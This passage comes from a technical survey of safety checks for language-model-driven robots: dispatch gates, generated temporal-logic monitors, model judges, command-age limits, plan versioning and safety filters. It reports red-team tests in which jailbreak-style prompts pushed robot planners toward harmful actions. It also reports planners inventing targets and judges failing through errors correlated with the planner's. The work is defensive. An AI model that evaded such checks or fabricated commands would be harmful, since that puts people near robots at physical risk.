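Most of the benefit came from reporting the failure at all. Naming the precondition saved some further attempts but hardly changed how many plans were correct. More than half of the plans that could run were still wrong, so judging a gate by how many commands eventually pass it can be misleading.

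Newer models seem to gain somewhat more from detailed failure messages. When Hübel and colleagues cut their failure messages to the skill's name and status, success on 161 text-based tasks fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on model size. On the real Spot robot, the software rejected a command to press a target because the robot had not yet surveyed the area, so the model ordered a survey and tried again. When the software rejected a navigation command because of a simulated battery level of 9%, the model reported the problem and gave up the task. Both were good responses, and a bare "failed" would have made it harder for the model to choose between them. The team ran each condition three times.

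When a gate refuses an action, the agent often fails the task anyway. In the airline tests, success on tasks where a gate intervened rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so about two thirds still failed. In those cases, the gate prevented a forbidden change to the booking, but the agent did not find a permitted way to do what the customer wanted.

Retries also need a limit, since each one adds the delay of another model call. *ros2_lingua* could replan in an endless loop until its developer capped it at one new plan. Salfity and colleagues allowed five retries, but even with templates, Gemma still produced no valid plan in 6 of 60 simulated tasks.

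Detailed feedback can lead the planner to change the user's request. If the gate returns "unknown place" and lists the known ones, the planner may substitute one of them, as it did in the helipad test. The gate therefore has to compare each new plan with the user's original request. If the requested place doesn't exist, the software should ask the user instead of the planner.

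## Using a language model to write or make the checks

The dispatch gates described so far enforce only rules that a programmer has written in code. Many other rules exist only as text, in laboratory manuals, hospital policies or a householder's instructions. To help a robot follow these, a language model can translate each rule into a formal constraint that ordinary code enforces, or it can act as a judge that reads each plan and decides whether the robot should carry it out. A person can inspect a translated rule before the robot uses it, whereas a judge reaches a new verdict on every plan.

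### From a sentence to a monitor

Take the rule "never enter a room while its door sensor reads closed". Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements about sequences of events. In LTL, G means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". For a storeroom, the rule becomes:

G(closed(storeroom) → ¬enter(storeroom))

A program can turn this formula into a monitor that reads the door sensor and the robot's next action at every step. The monitor blocks the action only if the sensor reads closed and the action would take the robot into the storeroom.

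| Time | Door sensor | Next action | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Open | Start navigate_to(storeroom) | Allows it |
| 10 s | Open | Continue along the corridor | Allows it |
| 20 s | Closed | Cross the doorway | Blocks it |

The command was valid at 0 s but stale at 20 s, so a single check at dispatch would have missed the problem. The monitor would not catch a fabricated command, though, because a robot sent on an invented errand breaks no rule by going in if the door is open.

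The translation must also cover cases that the sentence doesn't. A broken sensor does not read "closed", so this formula lets the robot in. The alternative G(enter(storeroom) → open(storeroom)) keeps it out unless the sensor reads "open". Both are reasonable translations, and somebody who knows the building should choose between them. In Huang and colleagues' Safety Chip system, people can make this choice when they check the LTL constraints, before the software enforces them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that models can also write such specifications from plain-language policies for software agents.

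### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which rewrites general rules such as "do not physically harm anyone" for the robot's current surroundings. A separate model, GPT-4o in the tests, receives the rules, a list of the robot's functions and a map of objects and regions. It does not receive the user's request, so a malicious user can't easily use the request to make it drop a rule. For a map with a person and a doorway, the model wrote G(¬goto(person_1)), which means the robot must never go to that person, and a second formula that lets the robot go to the doorway only if it later leaves.

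Ordinary code joins the formulas, converts them into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot may execute it. The paper describes the method as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but the published algorithm either accepts the whole plan or replaces it with the safety formulas alone.

RoboGuard's formulas refer to actions at places, such as goto(storeroom), not to sensor readings. To apply the door rule, the model would have to find a closed door on the map and write G(¬goto(storeroom)). That formula becomes wrong when somebody opens the door. If the door instead closes after the model writes the rules, no rule stops the robot until the model runs again. A generated rule can therefore go out of date just as a command can. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate, current map as a requirement.

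The team tested seven kinds of harmful request, such as blocking an emergency exit, in ten wordings and three simulated environments. With prompts designed to defeat the planner's own safeguards, the robot's planner produced the harmful behaviour in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. All the safe tasks went ahead. In tests of 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the rate from 100% to zero. When the rule-writing model had to produce formulas without reasoning first, the rate in one set of simulated environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The enforcement code was the same, so the extra failures came from worse formulas.

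These tests used deliberate requests for harm. They show nothing about a planner that invents a room or acts on an old observation.

### SafeGate

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which examines the user's request before any plan exists. A model looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards in the task, the surroundings and what is known about the user. It also lists missing facts. The software matches each hazard to a template people wrote in advance.

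Deterministic code then makes the decision. It rejects the request if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It defers if a hazard has no template, if a critical fact is missing or if the model's assessment of a critical hazard is uncertain. Otherwise, it authorises the task. But a model produces the hazard report, and the code cannot account for a hazard that the report omits.

For an authorised task, the software combines the templates into a contract with three kinds of condition. For a request to carry hot coffee to a child, they might be:

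- an invariant, which must hold at every step, such as "the cup is upright";
- a guard, which is a precondition for one action, such as "an adult is present" before the robot hands over the cup;
- an abort condition, which stops the robot at once, such as "a person is within 30 cm of the moving arm".

A solver checks the plan against the contract, and a monitor repeats the checks around each action while the robot works. The door rule would fit here as a guard.

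The main test used 230 written requests and covered only the steps up to the decision. The table gives the percentage of requests that each system accepted or deferred. SELP is another system that checks plans against temporal logic. The two models without SafeGate judged each request directly from a prompt.

| System | Safe requests accepted | Unsafe requests accepted | Ambiguous requests deferred |
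|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 92.8 | 0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8 | 0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0 | 0 | 71.7 |
| SELP | 85.5 | 26.0 | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7 | 39.0 | Cannot defer |

GPT-4o alone also accepted no unsafe requests, so the benefit of SafeGate's structure was that it blocked far fewer safe ones. The last column is the most relevant to phantom commands, because a model given an ambiguous request may invent a target. SafeGate failed to ask about more than two thirds of the ambiguous requests, which Obi and colleagues define as those where asking is the right response, though they describe its deferrals as selective.

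SafeGate also blocked all 30 scenarios in a household simulator, whereas RoboGuard allowed 28. Every scenario was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored just as well. The team that built SafeGate also built the benchmark, so it probably favours hazards the team had already thought of. The contracts and the monitor are the part that could catch a stale command, but the paper reports only qualitative results for them, from a real robot.

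### LabGuard

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained model to translate rules from laboratory manuals and chemical safety sheets, sentence by sentence, into records with fixed fields. For example, the record for a warning not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite lists both substances, covers pouring, transferring and mixing, and specifies that the software should block the action. A compiler rejects records it cannot use and turns the rest into monitors, using a library of ready-made checks. Before each action, the monitor checks the current contents of the containers.

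The clearest test replayed 100 simulated scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. Monitors compiled from the trained model's records caught 41 of the 70, while those compiled from human-labelled records caught 54. The library lacked the kinds of check needed to catch the remaining 16, even with a perfect translation. The other 13 of the model's 29 misses were translation errors. The model's monitors also raised seven false alarms.

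In a second test, with rules from sources the model had not trained on, the rate of unsafe events was 39.5% with monitors the model wrote before training and 23.8% with monitors it wrote after. With a simple pattern-matching program, the rate was 34.2%. All the tests were in simulation.

Because the monitor reads the containers just before the robot pours, it could catch a pour that was safe when planned but became dangerous when somebody refilled the beaker. Yang and colleagues did not specifically test invented or outdated commands.

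### A model as the judge

A language model can judge a plan without a formula or library of checks. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) asked four models to find mistakes in 100 household action sequences. In one pass, the models found 68 to 80% of the mistakes, compared with 22% for a rule-based program, and 85 to 100% of the mistakes they reported were real. They caught mistakes such as switching off a microwave before switching it on, but they also wrongly flagged some necessary steps, such as picking up a plate for the second time.

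The sequences came from people, not from a planner, and the judges received only text. They could recognise that a remote control does not belong in a cooking task, but could not have detected that the pan was missing from the kitchen.

The information given to a model that judges records can matter more than the model's capability. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the records of a simulated support desk, such as an invented product code or a refund without an eligibility check. Some of these faults left the final reply unchanged. A model that read only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76% of them, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free records equally often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty records from clean ones. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and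 none of 100 clean records. It still caught only 18% of invented promises in the reply.

A robot's judge should receive the skill results and sensor readings, not just the planner's account of them. Some of this checking does not need a model. Mohammadi's rule checker caught every invented product code and every skipped eligibility check.

### CT-SAFR's four layers

*CT-SAFR* (Temel, 2026) combines code, repeated answers from a model and a human operator. Temel tested it on a simulated warehouse robot whose planner, Mistral-7B, writes out its reasoning before choosing an action.

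| Layer | What it does | Catch rate for its own kind of fault | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Code looks for circular or unsupported reasoning | 98.7% | 12 ms |
| Physical | Code checks distances, loads and joint limits | 99.8% | 45 ms |
| Semantic | The planner answers five times, and the software compares the answers and checks known facts | 94.2% | 380 ms |
| Interpretability | The software shows an operator a summary and warnings | 94.0% | 25 ms |

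The robot proceeds if at least four answers in the semantic layer match. If only three match, it moves slowly and keeps a greater distance, and if fewer match, it asks a person. The rate in the last row is the accuracy of human operators in 50 scenarios. The 25 ms in that row is the time the software takes to prepare the display, while the operators took 4.7 s on average to respond.

Overall, Temel reports that the system caught 96.4% of faults in 500 scenarios, with 4.6% false alarms and a total delay of 462 ms. Over 1,000 simulated hours, unsafe outputs fell from 18.3% to 2.4%. Of the four systems, only this one had a test category for invented facts, although these were in the planner's reasoning and were not necessarily commands.

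The contribution of each layer is uncertain because the results with layers removed are hard to reconcile. With only the physical layer, 9.3% of outputs were unsafe. With the structural layer and the operator display as well, 12.7% were unsafe, although extra checks should not let more faults through.

Comparing five answers from one model works best for catching random inventions. If the planner names a different nonexistent shelf each time, the answers disagree. But if a word in the request strongly suggests a washing machine, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, all five answers may include the same nonexistent machine.

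### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose 10% of a planner's plans are wrong and a judge independently misses 10% of those. Then 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of all plans are wrong and get through. But if both models read the same scene description, and it sometimes lists a cup that somebody has taken away, the judge can't detect the errors that come from the description. If it therefore misses 60% of the wrong plans, 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of all plans are wrong and get through.

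The table shows how the judge could miss so many without becoming less competent.

| Out of 1,000 plans | Independent errors | Shared faulty description |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong because of the description, all missed | 0 | 56 |
| Wrong for other reasons, 10% missed | 10 of 100 | 4 of 44 |
| Wrong plans that get through | 10 | 60 |

A second judge given the same description could remove only some of the last four, but a new camera image could expose many of the 56.

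These percentages are invented, but models do share errors, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

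Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models that judged pairs of written answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper estimates how many independent judges a group of n is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

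where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For these three, ρ was 0.56, so they were worth 3 / 2.12 ≈ 1.4 judges. Ten judges made from five smaller models, each run with two different prompts, were worth about 3.5. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automatic judge made correlated errors.

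None of these studies used robot plans, so their figures don't apply directly to them. But the studies suggest that a designer should measure how often the judge misses the planner's own errors instead of multiplying two separate error rates.

Generated rules have the same weakness. RoboGuard's rule-writing model reads the same map as the planner. If a person is missing from the map, the planner may send the robot through the place where they are standing, and there will be no rule against it.

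### The time a judge takes

A judge also makes the command older. If the planner's answer is based on an image that is 2 s old and the judge takes 3 s, the robot acts on an image that is 5 s old. The judge's approval is also out of date, since it applies to the scene in that image.

CT-SAFR added only 462 ms, but it used a small model on a local graphics card. A larger model may take much longer. Shaji and colleagues measured 30 to 150 s per request for Claude Sonnet 4, the most successful model in their robot tests, and called it impractical for robots that have to react quickly.

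The judge's delay can do less harm if the judge runs first and code then compares the command with current sensor readings. A rule translated in advance avoids this delay because no model has to run at dispatch.

### Which checks to leave to a model

The main argument for checks made by models is that they can cover more cases. Obi and colleagues point out that hand-written constraints catch only what an engineer thought to check. Nobody is likely to write a rule for every combination of object, room and person in a home, and a model may detect a bad combination that no rule mentions. A model can also draft hundreds of rules from a manual faster than a programmer could.

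The argument for an independent mechanism is that its protection doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) illustrates this with a 2023 study in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. When GPT-4 also judged the plans, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones and rejected one of 55 valid ones, so its 100 checks would have prevented seven bad executions. A symbolic validator, ordinary code that encodes the task's rules, would have prevented all 45. GPT-4 is now old, and it had already had a chance to revise plans it objected to, so the remaining errors were probably ones it could not recognise. A better judge would still only lower the error rate, whereas the validator rejects every plan that breaks its rules.

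The validator, like a dispatch gate, can work only as well as its rules and its facts about the world allow. The same is true of mechanisms closer to the motors, such as control barrier functions, which change a dangerous motion instead of rejecting a plan.

For rules that code can express, it is sensible to have a model draft the formula, a person review it and code enforce it. A model judge can then look for problems that the rules don't cover, provided it can only add refusals or questions. Its false alarms will cause delays, but its mistakes cannot make the robot accept a command that the code has refused.

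Some questions, such as which of two bowls the user meant, have no independent check. Samani and Atkeson describe a planner called KnowNo that asks the user in such cases. Its developers first run it on example instructions with known answers to set a score threshold. Given a new instruction, the robot acts only if exactly one possible action scores above the threshold, and otherwise asks the user to choose. The correct action scores above the threshold with a probability the user selects, such as 90%, as long as new instructions resemble the examples.

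## Checking that a command is still current

A command can name a real place, match the user's request and break no rule, but be based on an observation that is several seconds old. To detect this, the software has to check how old the observation is, which plan the command belongs to, or whether the facts behind the command still hold. The table compares five checks, from the simplest to the most demanding, against the five ways a command goes out of date.

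| Check | Slow model | Late messages | Cancelled goal | Old plan, new facts | Long chunk of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller timeout | No | No | No | No | No |
| Message expiry | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Age of the observation | Yes | Yes | No | Only when the plan passes the age limit | Yes, if the software checks every action |
| Plan version | No | Only if a newer plan exists | Yes | Only if the new facts led to a new plan | No |
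| Retest of the plan's facts | Yes, for those facts | Yes, for those facts | Only if the goal is one of them | Yes | Only between chunks |

### Timeouts and expiring messages

A controller timeout measures the time since the last command arrived. It halts the robot when commands stop arriving, but it doesn't detect stale commands, because any command that arrives restarts the timer, however old it is.

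Newer ROS 2 controllers also check each command's timestamp. A contributor to ros2_control, the standard ROS 2 controller framework, explained in the thread *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi* that the framework's controllers for mobile bases discard velocity messages with timestamps older than the timeout. If a link fails for two seconds and then delivers 40 stored commands at once, a controller with a 0.5 s timeout discards about 30 and accepts the 10 newest.

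ROS 2's messaging system has settings for the same problem. "Deadline" is the longest expected gap between messages. If a gap exceeds it, the system notifies the program, which must handle the gap itself. "Lifespan" is how long a message stays valid after the sender publishes it, and the system silently drops expired messages. A queue that holds only one message also prevents a burst of queued commands, since each new command replaces the one before it.

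All these limits usually count from the moment a program sends the message, so they miss the time a model spent computing it.

### Counting from the observation

The timestamp has to record when the observation was made, and every program along the way has to pass it on unchanged, so that the receiver can detect delay from a slow model. The receiver subtracts the timestamp from the current time to get the command age, and rejects the command if this exceeds the validity horizon, the greatest age at which the robot may still execute it. If a command is based on several observations, its timestamp is that of the oldest.

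Subtracting timestamps gives the wrong age if the clocks disagree. Suppose a server stamps the camera images and its clock is 300 ms ahead of the robot's. An image that is 400 ms old then looks 100 ms old and passes a limit of 250 ms. Clock synchronisation reduces the offset, and a cautious designer subtracts the remaining error from the limit. The method for remote steering described earlier avoids the problem because both times come from the robot's clock. The receiver should also refuse a command with a negative age, because that means a clock is wrong.

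The same check can cut short a chunk of actions. If each action lasts 20 ms and the first is 90 ms old when the robot executes it, a horizon of 250 ms allows nine actions before the robot needs a new chunk.

### The dispute over the ghost-command guard

Many robot bases accept only velocity commands that carry no timestamp. For these, the developer who started the ghost-command thread wrote ros2_kinematic_guard, a program that runs between the incoming commands and the controller. Twenty times a second, it compared the last two commands with the last two odometry readings, which are the robot's own estimates of its motion. From these it computed a score that rose with irregular timing, signs of a stale command, excessive acceleration or jerk, and disagreement between the commanded and measured motion. When the score exceeded a threshold, the guard stopped the motion, discarded the suspect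 commands and let nothing through until fresh commands and odometry arrived.

Three other developers raised objections or suggested alternatives. One was surprised that anybody sends velocities over Wi-Fi. His team had found this unreliable and switched to relative positions, such as "move half a metre forward". He also said that an instant stop is dangerous for many robots. The author agreed that a 500 kg vehicle should slow down gradually, though a 1 kg test robot can stop instantly. But he defended using velocities, because many navigation programs and motor drivers offer nothing else, and because an overloaded computer inside the robot can delay commands too.

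Another developer recommended stamping each command with the time of the video frame it was based on. The author replied that off-the-shelf drivers cannot read such a stamp. The ros2_control contributor then pointed out that the project's controllers already drop old commands and limit acceleration, which covered much of what the guard did.

The author accepted that this protection belongs close to the hardware. But a controller drops a stale command locally, so a fleet manager or an accident investigator may never learn of it. He therefore refocused the project on monitoring. It now publishes the score as a diagnostic message and in a format modelled on VDA 5050, an interface between mobile robots and fleet software.

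That was probably the right decision, because the score compares a command with the robot's motion and not with its surroundings. If the robot is driving at 0.4 m/s and an old command for 0.4 m/s arrives, they match even if somebody has just stepped in front of the robot. A sudden but correct swerve, however, could look like a fault. A false alarm does little harm in a log but may stop a working robot if the guard controls the brakes. The developer offered a simulated test with artificial delays and odometry, asked others for recordings from real robots, and gave no detection or false-alarm rates.

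### Two bounds on the validity horizon

*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) states as a design rule that the horizon must be at least the total delay plus a margin for variation. Otherwise, the robot will refuse nearly every command. If the horizon equals the median delay, the robot refuses half the commands.

There is also an upper bound, set by how far things move. Suppose the robot can tolerate a position error e and the gap to the nearest person or object closes at speed v. A command of age T is then wrong by up to v × T, so T has to stay below e / v. Together, the bounds are

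total delay + margin ≤ T < e / v

These figures are illustrative, not published results. If the robot tolerates a position error of 0.6 m and the gap closes at 2.4 m/s, the horizon can be at most 0.6 / 2.4 = 0.25 s. If the model takes 2 s to answer, the horizon must also be longer than 2 s, so no horizon meets both limits. The robot rejects every command if the horizon is shorter than 2 s, and may act on a position that is off by 4.8 m if it is longer.

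| Situation | Closing speed | Upper bound for an error of 0.6 m | Room for a 2 s model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and person approach each other | 2.4 m/s | 0.25 s | No |
| Person approaches a robot that is standing still | 1.4 m/s | 0.43 s | No |
| Robot approaches a shelf | 1.0 m/s | 0.60 s | No |
| Robot approaches a shelf slowly | 0.2 m/s | 3.0 s | Yes |

Slowing the robot helps near a shelf but not near people, because a person keeps walking at 1.4 m/s even if the robot stands still. A model this slow therefore cannot safely send velocities in a room where people are walking.

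The reasoning layer can still send goals. "Drive to the workshop" does not depend on where a person stood two seconds ago, and a local navigation program can choose the velocities from laser scans less than 0.1 s old. The goal may stay valid for minutes, since the workshop doesn't move. It goes out of date when the user changes their mind or somebody locks the door, and neither happens after a fixed time. A robot therefore needs a different horizon for each type of command, and goals also need checks that do not depend on age.

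Continuous control raises the lower bound further. A velocity command has to remain valid until the next one arrives, or the robot will stop between commands. If the delay is 0.2 s and a new command arrives every 0.2 s, the horizon has to be at least 0.4 s.

### A deadline on a small robot

*Plug-and-Play LLM Knowledge Extraction for Robot Navigation* (2026) tests an age limit on a TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled research robot, in a 5 × 5 m maze with traffic signs. An ordinary control program sends 50 velocity commands a second. As the robot approaches a sign, DistilGPT-2, a small language model running onboard, suggests a better speed and turning rate. Each suggestion takes about 186 ms, or nine control cycles, and the control program never waits for it.

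Each suggestion carries the timestamp of the robot state it was based on. The control program discards any suggestion that is too old, badly formed or outside the speed limits. It averages a valid suggestion with its own command and keeps using that suggestion until a newer one arrives or the time limit runs out. If there is no valid suggestion, the program switches to its own command alone within 5 ms.

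The team ran 60 trials per condition, half in simulation and half on the real robot. With the control program alone, the robot stopped an average of 24.6 cm from the target. Smoothing the program's commands reduced this to 21.2 cm, and the model's suggestions reduced it to 15.9 cm. The program accepted 81% of the suggestions and rejected 12% as late, 5% for breaking the speed limits and 2% as malformed.

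The deadline refused about one in eight commands, and the robot remained usable. But the trials do not show that those refusals prevented any harm, because no condition ran without the deadline. In the example trajectory, the control program's setpoints were 0.06 m/s or less, and at that speed the robot covers at most 1.1 cm in 186 ms. The maze also contained no moving obstacles, so the upper bound on the horizon was generous. The team chose the limit from delays measured on the robot, which addresses only the lower bound. The timestamp also seems to leave out the time the camera and sign detector needed, so the true command age was somewhat higher.

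### Two robots and five gates

Dwedar and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and Heilbronn University, make the age of a command one of five safety conditions. Their system directs a four-legged Unitree Go2, which has a camera, and SVEA, a small robot car without one. Both send their position and motion to a central server, and the car relies on what the Go2 sees. Each command has to pass five gates:

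1. **Matching times.** The timestamps of the camera image and the robots' position and motion data must agree within a tolerance. Otherwise, the server might combine an old image with the car's current position.
2. **Valid format.** A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, describes the scene in a fixed format, and the server discards incomplete or contradictory descriptions.
3. **Usable geometry.** The server must be able to convert the description into obstacles, a safe corridor and a goal on the floor.
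4. **Reachability.** The server computes every position each robot could reach in the next 1.5 s. That region must avoid the obstacles, stay inside the corridor and not overlap the other robot's region.
5. **Freshness.** The robot executes the command only if its age is between zero and the validity horizon.

Before the fourth gate, another model, Qwen3, proposes one of a few labels, such as PROCEED or HOLD. The label only determines which movement the server tests. If any gate's check fails, the robots hold their position, stop or wait for a new path. The server also enlarges every obstacle by several margins, one of which covers the distance a robot can travel during the delay.

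The team estimated the delay of each stage when it designed the system:

| Stage | Expected range | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Network transport | 5–25 ms | 15 ms |
| Timestamp check | 1–8 ms | 5 ms |
| Scene description (Qwen2.5-VL) | 350–1,200 ms | 750 ms |
| Conversion to geometry | 5–35 ms | 20 ms |
| Proposal (Qwen3) | 120–600 ms | 300 ms |
| Reachability for both robots | 20–160 ms | 100 ms |
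| Sending the command | 2–15 ms | 10 ms |
| Total | 503–2,043 ms | 1,200 ms |

The paper states that these are not measurements. The range in the last row is the sum of the others. If every stage took its longest expected time, the total would exceed 2 s.

The horizon was 1.5 s when the path was clear and 2.0 s when a person was moving about. Dwedar and colleagues justify the longer horizon by the greater variability of the scene, but a moving person is a reason to shorten the limit on a command's age. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 m in two seconds, and the people the system detected were on average 0.91 m away. The reachability check also covers only the next 1.5 s, so a robot could start a two-second-old command after that period had ended.

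The paper is also unclear about which time the timestamp records. It calls it the command's timestamp but describes it as the time of the snapshot behind the command. If the timestamp records when the command was sent, a command with a budgeted delay of 1.2 s could be 3.2 s old when the robot executes it.

The tests took place in four indoor scenes and lasted 65.1 s in total:

| Scene | Duration | Decisions | Motion approved |
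|---|---|---|---|
| Office, clear path to a goal | 24 s | 720 | 56.4% |
| Stairwell | 12 s | 361 | 0% |
| Corridor with a pedestrian | 14 s | 421 | 47.7% |
| Following a person at close range | 15 s | 451 | 37.9% |

The stairwell case is the most instructive because there was no object to hit, so a check for obstacles alone would have let the robot drive towards the stairs. The server refused every movement because each would have taken the robot out of the safe corridor.

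These results support the fourth gate much more than the fifth. The paper gives no count of commands refused for their age, and its list of refusals observed in the tests includes none. It describes eight comparison conditions, including one with added network delay, but the team has not run them. The server made 30 decisions a second, but the budget allows less than one full pass through both models in that time, so most decisions must have reused an earlier scene description. This makes a clear definition of age more important.

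Dwedar and colleagues list further limits: two robots, one moving person, uncluttered rooms, a flat floor, dependence on camera calibration, and a central server whose failure would halt both robots. This section draws on their principle that a late command is unsafe even if it has passed every other test.

### Plan version numbers

A version number lets the dispatch gate reject a recent reply to a cancelled goal, which an age limit would accept. Suppose the plan for fetching a cup has version 7. When the user cancels, ordinary code raises the number to 8. If the model then replies to a request made under version 7, the gate refuses the reply.

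The software should attach the number to the request and match it to the reply itself, because the model could miscopy the number into its answer. The gate only refuses new commands, so the software also has to cancel any skill already running. For robot arms without a smooth stop of their own, ros2_control can slow the arm to a halt when a program cancels a trajectory.

*Proactive AI* (2026) applies the same idea to a dialogue system, which ties each plan to a numbered state of the conversation. If another message arrives while the model is planning, the number no longer matches, and the plan's messages and changes do not take effect. A robot that copied this exactly would discard a good plan if the user said "thank you" during planning. Raising the number only when the goal or the plan changes would be better.

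In Retriever, Zhao and colleagues' system for programming robots whose modules run at different speeds, each proposed plan includes a record of the robot's estimate of its surroundings when planning began and the skill it was running. A monitor adopts the plan only while that context remains compatible with the current situation, and otherwise drops it or requests another. By default, the robot finishes its current skill before switching to a new plan. If it is on step C when a new plan A, B, C, D, E arrives, it completes C and continues with D.

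Under Retriever's timing rules, a module can take either the latest value, if it is no older than a set limit, or all values from a recent period. If there is no valid value, the rule determines whether the module keeps the last one for a limited time, marks it as expired or triggers a fallback. Each periodic module also has a rule for when it falls behind, which may drop the missed steps or run them late. Running them late suits a program that keeps records, but it could make a motor controller replay old movements.

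On a real two-armed robot, Retriever completed 73% of the steps in a task of finding and using a spice, but only 15% without replanning. The difference shows that replanning helps, but the published comparisons include no run with only the check for outdated plans turned off, so how much that check contributes is unknown.

### Retesting the facts behind a plan

A program can hold the newest facts and the newest plan and still act wrongly, if the plan was based on older facts. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives an example from software agents. One agent plans a shipment from version 3 of an order. The customer cancels, which creates version 4, but nobody replaces the plan. Another agent then fetches the latest plan and the latest order, and ships the goods. Checking that each record is the newest of its kind would not catch this error.

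PlanFence stores each plan with the exact versions of the facts it was based on. Just before an important action, it compares three versions of each fact: the one the plan used, the one the agent now holds, and the current one according to the program responsible for that fact. The action goes ahead only if all three match. If they don't, PlanFence fetches the new facts and allows one new plan. If that plan is also out of date, or some evidence is missing, it blocks the action.

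The team tested this in 30 tasks, each with five agents based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and changed a requirement after planning. Agents that only refreshed their facts after choosing an action carried out the outdated action in all 30 tasks. With PlanFence, all 30 ended correctly. A system with one central store of plans and facts did equally well, so PlanFence's advantage is that it needs no such store.

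Refreshing the facts earlier was not enough either. In another test, the agent that acted received the new requirement before it chose, and it chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks. But the agent that reviewed the result still had the old requirement and undid the correct actions, so no task succeeded. Two robots that share a plan could fail in the same way if only one receives an update.

The check added a delay of 143 to 237 ms per action over simulated mobile networks, however often the facts changed. Announcing every change to every agent took 52 ms when changes were rare but 1,196 ms when they were frequent. Up to roughly one change per action, announcing took less time than the check or about the same. A delay of 200 ms is acceptable before a robot starts a skill, but would use up most of a 0.25 s horizon.

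PlanFence can also block a task indefinitely if the relevant facts change faster than the model can plan. If changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance that none arrives during a planning time δ is e^(−λδ). The formula is not in the paper, but it fits the team's simulated results well:

| Planning time | Relevant changes per second | Tasks completed | Expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
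| 1 s | 0.25 | 22 of 30 | 23 |
| 1 s | 1 | 9 of 30 | 11 |
| 1 s | 2 | 4 of 30 | 4 |
| 2 s | 0.25 | 16 of 30 | 18 |
| 2 s | 1 | 4 of 30 | 4 |
| 2 s | 2 | 0 of 30 | 1 |

By the same formula, a robot whose planner takes 3 s, in a place where a relevant fact changes every 5 s on average, would get a usable new plan only 55% of the time. When only unrelated facts changed, PlanFence completed all 30 tasks even at two changes a second. It therefore helps to record only the facts a plan depends on, but if one is left out, changes to it go unchecked. Chen and colleagues consider it safe to record every fact the software supplied to the model, because the extra ones can only cause more replanning or block an action.

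A fact can change after a successful check but before the robot acts. This happened in one of 252 simulated actions, about 9 ms after PlanFence had received the fact's current version. The gap is much longer when a robot checks a table and then takes four seconds to lower a cube onto it.

Nobody has tested PlanFence on a robot, and using it on one would require two changes. First, the software would have to accept small differences instead of requiring an identical version, because a person's measured position differs slightly in every image. Second, and more importantly, the robot would have to check stored facts against new images. An order changes only when a program writes a new version, but a glass can appear on a table without any program recording it. The stored fact "the table is empty" would then keep its version number and pass the check. Getting a new image of the table takes a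 fraction of a second if the camera already faces it and much longer if the robot has to turn round.

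## Limiting physical harm when a wrong command gets through

Some phantom commands will pass every check described so far, but a safety filter limits the harm they can do. This code runs next to the controller, predicts the physical effect of each command, and changes or blocks any command whose effect would break a limit. The filtering does not depend on where a command came from, so it works the same way for an invented command, a stale one or a programmer's typo.

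Filters of this kind also protect people from human errors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system that needed no information about the cause of the dive detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

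Because the filter is independent of the main controller, engineers don't have to verify it again when they change that controller, according to Hobbs and colleagues. A robot's developer could therefore replace the language model and keep the filter. Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

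### Fixed limits and an emergency stop

The simplest filter compares each command with fixed limits. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) presents software that connects language models to ROS 2 robots. On the TurtleBot3, the software rejects any direct velocity command above 1.0 m/s or 1.5 rad/s and returns the reason to the model. A list of permitted interfaces also lets the model send velocities, set navigation goals and read sensors, but prevents it from changing the robot's parameters or sending speeds through another topic, either of which could bypass the limit.

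The team tested four models with ten prompts designed to provoke violations, such as "Maximum speed, no limits". The table gives the percentage of trials in which ROSClaw blocked at least one command. The last column shows how far the requested speed typically exceeded the limit when a model broke it.

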